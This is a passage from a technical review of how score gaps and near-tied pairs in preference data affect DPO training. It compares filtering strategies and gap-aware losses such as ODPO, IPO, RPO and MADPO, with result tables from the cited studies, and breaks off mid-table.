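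| Rejected response | Chosen response has the highest score | Chosen response is 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

Within each column, only the rejected responses differ; the prompts, chosen responses and number of pairs are the same. When the chosen response had the highest score, the win rate barely changed whether the rejected one was average or far below average. But rejecting a response two standard deviations above the mean (roughly the top 2%) cut the win rate by about 20 points.

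Even those pairs helped, since the untrained model's win rate was 23.8%. (One of the paper's tables gives 16.6%, which is probably a copying error because the same figure appears elsewhere as another model's result.) In the main experiment, none of the 84 trained models did worse than its starting point.

The size of the gap may not fully explain the results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 400 is about three standard deviations above the mean, so the first pairing in each column has a gap of about one standard deviation. Of these two pairings, the one whose chosen and rejected responses were both better did worse, at 28.4% compared with 35.2%. For gaps of about two standard deviations, the figures are 42.3% and 46.8%, and for gaps of three they are almost equal. This fits the concern that DPO does damage by making good responses less likely. However, the highest of several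 hundred scores is the most likely to be an overestimate, so some pairs in the first column may be in the wrong order.

In a draw of four from the same bell curve, the runner-up scores about 0.7 standard deviations below the best response on average, a smaller gap than any in the table. But the rejected runner-up is less exceptional, only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

Pairs with the widest gaps weren't the best either. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. They attribute the decline to overfitting, because the lowest of several hundred scores belongs to an outlier and the training loss fell further on these pairs than on any others they tracked. The loss hardly fell on pairs that combined the top-scoring response with the one two standard deviations above the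 mean. To avoid overfitting, they take the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected one from a random five.

Wide gaps also worked better in an experiment on image generators. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and scored them with an image reward model. They then ran DPO on all six pairs, on only the pair with the largest score gap, or on only the pair with the smallest. The largest-gap pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final result, and the smallest-gap pairs gave the worst. Training on all six pairs fell in between, even though they included the largest-gap pair.

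This design changes the quality of the chosen image as well as the gap. The largest-gap pair always contains the best of the four images, while the smallest-gap pair can come from anywhere in the ranking, so its chosen image is often the second or third best.

### Wider gaps or better chosen responses?

Pan and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on UltraFeedback prompts and measured quality with a strong reward model. In some datasets, they kept the chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

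| Average score of chosen responses | Average score gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised scores by 7 to 9 points. Narrowing the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical lowered scores by only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Training on the first dataset gave a score 4.6 points higher than training on the fourth, but that difference can't be attributed to the wider gaps alone, because the first dataset also has better chosen responses.

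A second test used five responses per prompt, ranked from best to worst. Training with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected gave a win rate of 36.5%. Using the second best as the rejected response instead lowered the win rate to 33.6%. Pairing the second worst as chosen with the worst as rejected lowered it to 25.8%.

These effects may be smaller than the 20-point drop that Xiao and colleagues found because the two studies cover different ranges of gaps. If the reward model's scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, judges would prefer the chosen response 79% of the time at a gap of 1.34, so most pairs in that dataset are probably not near-ties. Xiao and colleagues also found little effect when the rejected response was average or worse, and a steep drop only when it was well above average. Both results are consistent with the size of the gap mattering much less once the chosen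 response is clearly better.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, question whether the chosen responses need to be good. Without using a judge, they had a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model write every rejected one. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although the chosen responses in that data came from much stronger models. GPT-4o rated those responses 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for the small model's.

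The smaller model sometimes wrote the better response, so some of these labels were wrong. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences did not help, giving an average of 62.9.

To study the score gap between paired responses, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Because the gap is averaged over each dataset, even datasets with wide average gaps may contain many near-ties.

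Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both datasets took their chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected responses from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. Training lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behavior less likely.

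A small gap alone can't explain these two failures. The 72-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 32-billion one, so pairing the 32-billion model with the 14-billion one must give a smaller average gap than pairing the 72-billion model with the 14-billion one. Yet training on the 32-billion and 14-billion pairs did not push the model below its starting point.

These findings conflict with Pan and colleagues' less than they seem to. In the test with five ranked responses, choosing the best response instead of the second worst raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points but GSM8K accuracy by only 1.1. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, most of which, like GSM8K, test knowledge, math, coding or similar skills. They also found that the quality of the chosen responses matters until it reaches roughly the level of the model being trained.

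In one of their smaller experiments, Geng and colleagues showed that training on pairs with a tiny difference can change a model's behavior greatly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in each response resulted in an average of 6.1.

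Most judges of overall quality would probably call two answers a near-tie if the only difference was that one had two headings and the other had three. The effect was enormous because every pair differed in the same direction and DPO sets no point at which the model should stop. A model may therefore learn very little from near-ties whose differences are random, but far too much if the differences are consistent.

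### One winner against three losers

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, make the case for using all the rejected responses. Their loss has no reference model. It gives each response a value between 0 and 1, the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With one chosen response $y_w$ and $N$ rejected responses, Xie and colleagues tried two ways of combining the comparisons:

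$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(p(y_w) - p(y_{l_i})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merged}} = -\log \sigma\Big(N\,p(y_w) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y_{l_i})\Big)$$

The separate loss treats A–B, A–C and A–D as three pairs. The merged loss adds up the three differences first, so A's large lead over D can make up for its small lead over B.

The model was a Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback with three rejected responses per prompt. Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an older version of GPT-4.

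| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before preference training | 4.62 | 3.3% |
| DPO | 5.93 | 15.9% |
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Best against all others, merged | 6.16 | 21.6% |
| Best against all others, separate | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| All ordered pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8% |
| All ordered pairs, separate | 5.72 | 14.6% |

Top-versus-rest labeling beat using a single random rejected response when training used the merged loss, but most of the benefit on Arena-Hard disappeared with the separate loss. The result therefore depends on the loss as well as the labels.

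Xie and colleagues argue that merging the rejected responses gives the model a better boundary between good and bad answers. The gradients support part of this. In the separate loss, each comparison has its own weight, $\sigma(p(y_{l_i}) - p(y_w))$, while in the merged loss all comparisons share one. Suppose A is the chosen response and B, C and D are rejected, with $p$ equal to 0.6 for A, B and C and 0.2 for D. The separate loss gives B and C a weight of 0.5 and D a weight of 0.4. The merged loss gives all three a weight of 0.4, so it pushes B and C down less.

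But this difference seems too small to explain a fourfold drop in win rate. When all four values are equal, the two gradients are identical. The values lie between 0 and 1, so the separate weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. The MT-Bench score also fell much less, from 6.16 to 5.84. Unstable training or a change in answer length could explain the drop in win rate, but Xie and colleagues tested only one base model and did not report lengths.

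The results for all ordered pairs make the pattern harder to interpret. Merging those pairs gives $3p(A) + p(B) - p(C) - 3p(D)$, which pushes B up instead of down. This should have helped if rejecting the runner-up were the main problem, but the merged loss scored only 7.8%. The separate loss did better on these pairs, whereas the merged loss did better with top-versus-rest labeling.

The success of the merged loss also doesn't show that top-versus-rest labeling is safe in DPO. In the merged loss, the gradient of $p(y)$ is $p(y)/|y|$ times the gradient of the log probability, so the push against a rejected response weakens as the response becomes less likely. DPO's gradient lacks this $p(y)$ factor, so the log probability of B can keep falling.

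### Dropping pairs that models find difficult

Developers can also filter pairs by how hard they are to learn. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Selective DPO. The researchers split the training data in half at random, run DPO on each half and measure the loss on the other half. They do this three times, so every pair gets three loss measurements from models that never trained on it. They then keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and train on them from easiest to hardest.

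On the binarized UltraFeedback, this raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. In tests on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

These difficult pairs differ from near-ties. The loss on a pair is about 0.69 when the models score both responses equally, and it is higher when they score the rejected response above the chosen one. The hardest pairs are therefore those whose labels contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data. In one, the chosen response is a gushing, childish answer to a question about World Cup tickets, and the rejected response is "Yes."

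Wrong labels don't fully explain the difficulty, because flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline in performance. Gao and colleagues also found that the gaps between GPT-4's scores overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs. Selective DPO probably removes many near-ties, but its success is little evidence of how near-ties in particular affect training.

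The filter lowered Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%, partly because math problems are common among the difficult pairs and partly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with a different judge, it raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-corrected rate from 9.4% to 8.9%.

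*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite filter. It ranks pairs by their implicit margin under a model already trained on preferences, and keeps those with the smallest margins because they should provide the strongest learning signal. This is consistent with the DPO gradient, which gives such pairs more weight. But a large gradient is useful only if the label is informative, and a near-tied pair can have a small implicit margin because there is no real difference in quality to learn.

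### Supervised training on tied pairs

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO handles near-ties badly, but they argue against discarding the responses. They first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Llama-3-8B did best after training on the widest gaps and worst after training on the narrowest.

Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, from widest to narrowest, then switches to supervised training on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. By default, it switches at a gap of 0.5, which leaves 7,387 pairs (12.1% of the dataset) for supervised training. Guo and colleagues found that the same share of pairs were exact ties. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores, so the remaining pairs are almost certainly all exact ties.

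Each chosen response scored highest of four, so supervised training on it teaches the model to imitate a good answer without also training it against an equally good one. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
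| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Supervised training helped on the exact ties, but extending it to pairs with a real difference removed the benefit. MixDPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval with Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but on Arena-Hard it lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%.

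In a robustness test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth. This put most of the ties in the DPO data and pairs with slightly wider gaps in the supervised data. The length-corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below that of ordinary DPO. Either DPO on ties harms the model or the result is very sensitive to small changes in the data.

They also ran DPO on only exact ties, the most direct test of what models learn from such pairs. After training on 2,000 ties, Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%, depending on whether the tied responses were good or bad. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to between 3.3% and 4.2%. These changes are small and go in opposite directions, but training was also short, at only about 16 steps if the batch size matched the main experiments.

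### Choosing pairs before the judge compares them

Selecting pairs by score gap normally requires scoring every response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judging needed by predicting the scores. For each prompt, 30 open models write responses, and a reward model estimates the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picks two responses for the judge to compare. The reward model is trained on each new batch of comparisons, so its predictions improve as the dataset grows.

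Two of Melikidze and colleagues' rules illustrate the choice between narrow and wide gaps. Double Thompson sampling, an established method for finding the best option, draws plausible scores from the reward model's estimates twice and takes the top response each time, so it tends to compare two strong responses. Their own variant takes the top response from one draw and the bottom response from the other, which favors a wide gap.

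They report that this variant and another rule, which selects for large gaps, consistently outperformed the established methods. These rules could match or beat earlier approaches with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data.

The new variant's advantage over double Thompson sampling probably doesn't come from the chosen responses being better. When both candidates are strong, the judge picks the better of the two, so the chosen response should be at least as good as when only one is strong. The biggest difference is in the rejected response, which is another strong candidate under double Thompson sampling and a weak one under the new variant.

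### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In ordinary datasets, filtering by score gap also changes which chosen responses remain. If the minimum gap is three points on a scale from 1 to 10, a chosen response that scores 9 can be paired with any response that scores 6 or lower, while one that scores 4 can be paired only with a response that scores 1. Filtering therefore tends to keep pairs whose chosen responses have higher scores.

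Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If four responses to a prompt score 8.6, 8.5, 8.4 and 8.3, a minimum gap of one point removes that prompt, so the filtered dataset has a smaller share of prompts that the models all handled well or all failed. A minimum gap of 1.5 points would remove half of the pairs in the binarized UltraFeedback, which means fewer training steps unless the developer compensates.

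Judges may favor longer answers when scoring the training data, and so may the language models that score the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval's length correction helps, but Selective DPO's raw and corrected results diverge, which shows how much the conclusion can depend on that correction.

A better experiment would sample many responses per prompt and score each one several times to measure the judge's error. It would pair one chosen response per prompt with rejected responses, matched for length, that score lower by, say, half, one, two and four times that error. It would then train on each gap size separately, using the same prompts, number of pairs and number of training steps, with several runs and a learning rate tuned for each gap size.

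The gap is the difference in quality between the two responses, so no experiment can change it while holding the quality of both fixed. A second series would therefore keep the rejected response the same and vary the chosen one. If narrow gaps do harm by making good answers less likely, then among pairs with the same gap, the harm should be greatest when the rejected response is good.

A further test would measure what near-ties add to a dataset of clear-cut pairs:

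| Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 20,000 clear-cut pairs | The baseline |
| The same, plus 10,000 more clear-cut pairs | The value of extra data |
| The same, plus 10,000 near-ties with the judge's labels | The value or harm of near-ties |
| The same, plus 10,000 near-ties with a random winner in each | Whether the judge's labels on near-ties contain useful information |

The results should include tasks with checkable answers, comparisons by people, and the probability that the model assigns to good responses it did not train on.

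Xiao and colleagues come closest to the first part of this design. They kept the prompts, the number of pairs and the chosen responses fixed, but did not relate the gaps to the judge's error or match the responses for length. Pang and colleagues come closest to the last part. They ran DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then either stopped, continued with DPO on the ties or switched to supervised training. Supervised training gave a better length-corrected win rate than stopping, but the ties always came last, so the order of training could have affected the result.

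### What developers do

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, its annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Meta kept the pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar responses. This filter requires ratings of preference strength, which many datasets don't include.

Geng and colleagues describe no comparable step in the Tülu 3 pipeline, also from 2024. Strong models wrote responses to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. The developers labeled the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, so some pairs could be nearly tied. But the average gap was wide enough to fall on the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute, used nearly the same recipe.

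Developers of more recent open models have tended to create pairs with wide gaps from the start instead of filtering out narrow ones. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 developers used delta learning in 2025, pairing a large model's responses with those of a much smaller one. The LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5 developers, as described earlier, paired the best response with the worst.

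Best-against-worst pairing requires a score for every response, but the developer can then drop pairs whose scores are still too close. Delta learning needs no judge, but it guarantees a gap between the chosen and rejected responses only on average. When both models answer an easy question correctly, the smaller model's response still gets the "rejected" label.

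## Which losses use the size of the score gap?

Filtering by score gap removes pairs just below a cutoff, while DPO treats pairs just above it like the clearest pairs in the dataset. A developer can avoid the cutoff by keeping every pair and using the score gap in the loss. Some losses set a minimum for the implicit margin, some set an exact value, and others change how much each pair counts. For near-ties, training stops pushing the two responses apart at a sensible point only if the loss sets an exact value and lowers it as the score gap narrows.

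### Offsets set a minimum

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $\Delta$ from the implicit margin. Their loss, ODPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta - \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the chosen response wins. Amini and colleagues prove that $\sigma(m - \Delta)$ is the probability that it wins by more than $\Delta$, once the random variation in the judge's preferences is included.

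ODPO sets a minimum margin of $\Delta$ but no maximum. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(\Delta - m)$, which never reaches zero, as in DPO. With an offset of zero, ODPO is the same as DPO. If the offset equals the score gap, the starting weight is 0.996 for A–D and 0.525 for A–B, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. This offset makes training push harder on clear pairs, but it doesn't reduce the push on near-ties.

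In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap, which behaves very differently. Writing $g$ for the gap, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma(m - \log g) = \log\big(1 + g\,e^{-m}\big)$$

The logarithm is negative for gaps below 1, so the loss on a near-tie is already small when the implicit margin is zero. The initial weight is $g/(1+g)$, or 0.09 for A–B and 0.85 for A–D. The loss still has no finite optimum, but a training run of ordinary length would separate A and B much less than under DPO, because the weight on A–B falls to 0.05 at an implicit margin of 0.64 instead of 2.94.

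SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a popular loss from 2024, has an offset that ignores the score gap. It drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, set out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big], \qquad a_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

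The constant $\gamma$ is the same for every pair, so raising it strengthens the push on near-ties and clear pairs alike.

Fan and colleagues tested this constant by training Pythia-2.8B on data with narrow gaps and data with wide ones. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on the narrow-gap data from 3.2% to 49.5%, but barely changed it on the wide-gap data (31.5% to 30.2%). They conclude that narrow gaps need a small $\gamma$. However, they set $\beta$ to 2 for the narrow-gap data and 10 for the wide-gap data. With $\gamma$ at 6, the typical token in a chosen response has to be 20 times as likely as one in the rejected response for the narrow-gap data, but only 1.8 times as likely for the wide-gap data. The low win rate on the narrow-gap data may therefore come from the choice of $\beta$.

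### Finite targets set an exact value

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to stop preferences from becoming absolute, replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m_\theta}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO's loss is lowest when the implicit margin is one half, and training reduces any margin larger than that. This target is the same for every pair in which the same response is always preferred. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching it multiplies the probability ratios of A to B and of A to D by 148 relative to the reference model. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, the factor for A and B should be 2.7. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, notes that IPO's target strengthens the signal from pairs with a reward gap below one half and weakens it for all others.

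IPO can distinguish near-ties from clear pairs if the data include repeated judgments of the same pair. When a share $p$ of judges prefer A, the optimal implicit margin is $p - \tfrac12$, or 0.025 if 52.5% prefer A. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so this rarely helps.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a loss whose target depends on the gap. NVIDIA had noticed that some rejected responses in its data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far behind. Its Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) sets a target margin of $b = \eta\,(s_w - s_l)$, where $\eta$ converts the judge's points into the units of the implicit margin. The loss on a pair is

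$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(m)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(m)}, \qquad \text{slope} = \sigma(m) - \sigma(b)$$

The slope is zero when $m = b$. If $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.1 for A–B and 5.6 for A–D. For an exact tie, the target is zero, so if training on other pairs has changed the two responses' relative probability, the loss pulls it back toward its original value. Balanced tie labels have the same effect on average.

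A loss can also use the score gap through soft labels, which give the probability $p$ that the chosen response is better instead of just recording that it won. The loss is the same average used earlier for mixed labels, with slope $\sigma(m) - p$. If $p = \sigma(b)$, it differs from RPO only by a constant and trains the model identically. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which Kyuyoung Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, derives these probabilities from the gap in quality. Label smoothing also uses soft labels, but with the same probability for every pair.

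When the target is proportional to the score gap, top-versus-rest labeling also preserves differences among the rejected responses. Under IPO, that labeling puts B, C and D the same distance below A, so training moves B and D equally. Under RPO, the three pairs place B 0.1 below A, C 0.2 below and D 5.6 below. Together, these targets place B 5.5 above D, although no pair compares them.

RPO's finite target can still require a large log-ratio difference, because it applies to the implicit margin, which includes $\beta$. NVIDIA searched values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1, and at 0.001 a target of 0.1 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 100. Like DPO, RPO also allows both responses to lose probability. NVIDIA saw this happen under DPO and kept a small supervised term on the chosen responses in both stages.

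Pulling pairs back can also lower the win rate when every pair has the same target. Fan and colleagues' loss sets a single target for a normalized difference in log probability and almost stops pushing once a pair exceeds it. With this loss, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2. When they changed the loss to pull pairs back to the target, the win rate was 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. IPO also pulls pairs back but reached 40.6% on the same data, so the poor result must depend partly on how Fan and colleagues normalize the difference.

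### Weights change how much a pair counts

A third option is to multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w \log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set $w$ to 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly people preferred the chosen response, which they liken to showing the model the stronger preferences more often. If $w$ is the score gap, the initial push is 0.05 for A–B and 2.8 for A–D. The small weight slows training on A–B, but the loss still falls as long as the implicit margin grows.

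Rho's method, MADPO, weights pairs in nearly the opposite way, because Rho considers narrow gaps the most informative. It first trains a reward model on the preference data. Let $g$ be the reward model's gap for a pair, positive if the model agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold and below 1 for larger ones. (Pairs on which the reward model strongly contradicts the label get a weight of 1, to keep training stable.) If labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the optimum is an implicit margin of $c$ times the true gap. With $c$ at 4, the target for A–B is 0.4 instead of 0.1. If A always wins in the data, there is again no limit.

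Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had a language model compare the summaries. MADPO's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from giving more weight to pairs with small score gaps. Against the original model, that change alone gave a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 80% to 83%, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO and 48% to 52% for only giving less weight to pairs with large gaps.

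The formula suggests another explanation for these results, which seem to show that training should push harder on near-ties. The table gives the weights for $c = 4$, the maximum in one of Rho's experiments.

| Size of the reward model's gap | Weight if it agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.003 |

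The closest pairs gain only 14%. The largest changes are to pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores, which nearly drop out of training. Much of MADPO's advantage may therefore come from ignoring labels that are probably wrong. The threshold in this experiment was a gap of 7, at which the Bradley–Terry probability is already 99.9%, so even A–D would count as a narrow pair.

### The running example under each loss

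The next table applies these losses to A–B and A–D. It treats the scores as Bradley–Terry rewards and sets $\alpha$, $\eta$ and the constant offset to 1. The initial push is the size of the slope when the implicit margin is zero. The IPO figures use its loss multiplied by $\beta^2$, which puts it on the same scale as the others.

| Loss | Initial push, A–B | Initial push, A–D | Best implicit margin, A–B | Best implicit margin, A–D |
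|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | No limit | No limit |
| Constant offset, as in SimPO | 0.73 | 0.73 | No limit | No limit |
| ODPO, offset equal to the gap | 0.52 | 0.996 | No limit | No limit |
| ODPO, logarithm of the gap | 0.09 | 0.85 | No limit | No limit |
| DPO weighted by the gap | 0.05 | 2.8 | No limit | No limit |
| IPO | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO or matching soft labels | 0.025 | 0.496 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

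In a short run, the initial push may matter more than the optimum. That push favors A–D by 56 to 1 with gap weighting, compared with 20 to 1 with RPO. The optimum becomes important when the developer trains for several passes over the same pairs, or when the model can easily memorize them.

### Do gap-aware losses work better?

The papers that introduced these losses mostly report gains over DPO, but they measure average performance across a whole dataset, and few show results for near-tied pairs separately.

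Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, using a classifier's scores as the reward. They tried many values of $\beta$ and identified the results with the best tradeoff between positive reviews and closeness to the original model. ODPO produced 100% of these results with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500, and 100% with 10,000. In a second task, ODPO nearly halved the toxicity of another model's text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

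The movie task comes close to testing near-ties because Amini and colleagues defined the reward so that two reviews with the same sentiment always have a gap of 0.5 or less. The logarithmic offset gives these pairs an initial weight of no more than one third, while pairs with opposite sentiments get between one half and two thirds. When Amini and colleagues used the raw gap as the offset instead, the model had to move more than twice as far from the original to become equally positive. This fits the idea that pushing on near-ties moves the model away from the original for little gain. But the logarithm also weakens the push on clear pairs, which would by itself keep the model closer to the original.

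The evidence is weaker for summaries, which people had rated on a seven-point scale. Amini and colleagues left exact ties out of the training data, so the closest pairs differed by one point. ODPO uses the logarithm of the gap, which is zero for a gap of one, so it treated these pairs exactly as DPO does. ODPO won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and each test used only 100 prompts.

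NVIDIA's results are impressive, but they are hard to interpret because the company ran DPO on 160,000 pairs, then three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, with each round starting from the previous model.

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.99 | 87.9% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5% | 61.7% |
| RPO, first round | 8.21 | 91.1% | 78.2% |
| RPO, second round | 8.31 | 91.8% | 79.9% |
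| RPO, third round | 8.22 | 92.3% | 79.9% |

The gain on IFEval is large, but RPO also had more data, a looser filter on the chosen responses and a better starting point than DPO. NVIDIA does not report another round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, which would have isolated the effect of the loss.

#### Targets that follow the model

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate offset for each pair using the policy's own implicit margin, and doesn't directly use the judge's score gap. The more widely the policy already separates a pair, the higher the offset, though a penalty keeps the offsets from drifting too far apart. When DPO training begins, every implicit margin is zero, so A–B and A–D get the same offset. Their offsets diverge only if the policy learns to separate one pair faster than the other. A policy that has learned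 to favor long responses could therefore give a high offset to a near-tie between a long and a short response, as if it were a clear pair.

Adding these offsets to DPO raised the average of three benchmark scores by 1.1 to 6.2 points across four models, and adding them to SimPO raised it by 2.1 to 5.8 points. But Sun and colleagues trained on the best and worst of five responses, which leaves few near-ties. The same choice of pairs may explain why IPO had a lower length-corrected win rate than DPO on three of the four models, because IPO's low, uniform target limits the margin on clear pairs and there were few near-ties to benefit from that limit.

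They also flipped some labels at random for one model. Their offsets improved on SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 points with 10% of labels flipped, and 1.6 points with 20% flipped. If the benefit came mainly from ignoring bad labels, it should have been larger with flipped labels than with the original ones. Random flips also imitate judge error poorly, because judge error falls mostly on near-ties.

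#### Comparing one preference with another

People may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to score each response. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use such judgments to set the offset. If A's lead over D is greater than A's lead over B, the current implicit margin for A–B becomes the offset for A–D:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m_{\text{stronger}} - \operatorname{clip}(\hat m_{\text{weaker}})\big)$$

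The hat marks a value from a slowly updated copy of the policy, and clipping keeps it between 0 and 10. Training changes only the stronger pair's margin.

Chittepu and colleagues simulated the judgments from UltraFeedback's scores and used two pairs together only if their gaps differed by at least one point, so a pair with a gap below one point could never be the stronger of the two. A–B would help set the floor for A–D, but the loss would not push A and B apart. The method therefore filters out near-ties as well as adding an offset.

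They compared two ways of choosing the judgments with several simpler losses, using Llama-3.2-3B. UltraRM, the judge in the first results column, is a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained.

| Training | Wins against DPO, judged by UltraRM | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 12.7% |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 55% | 12.1% |
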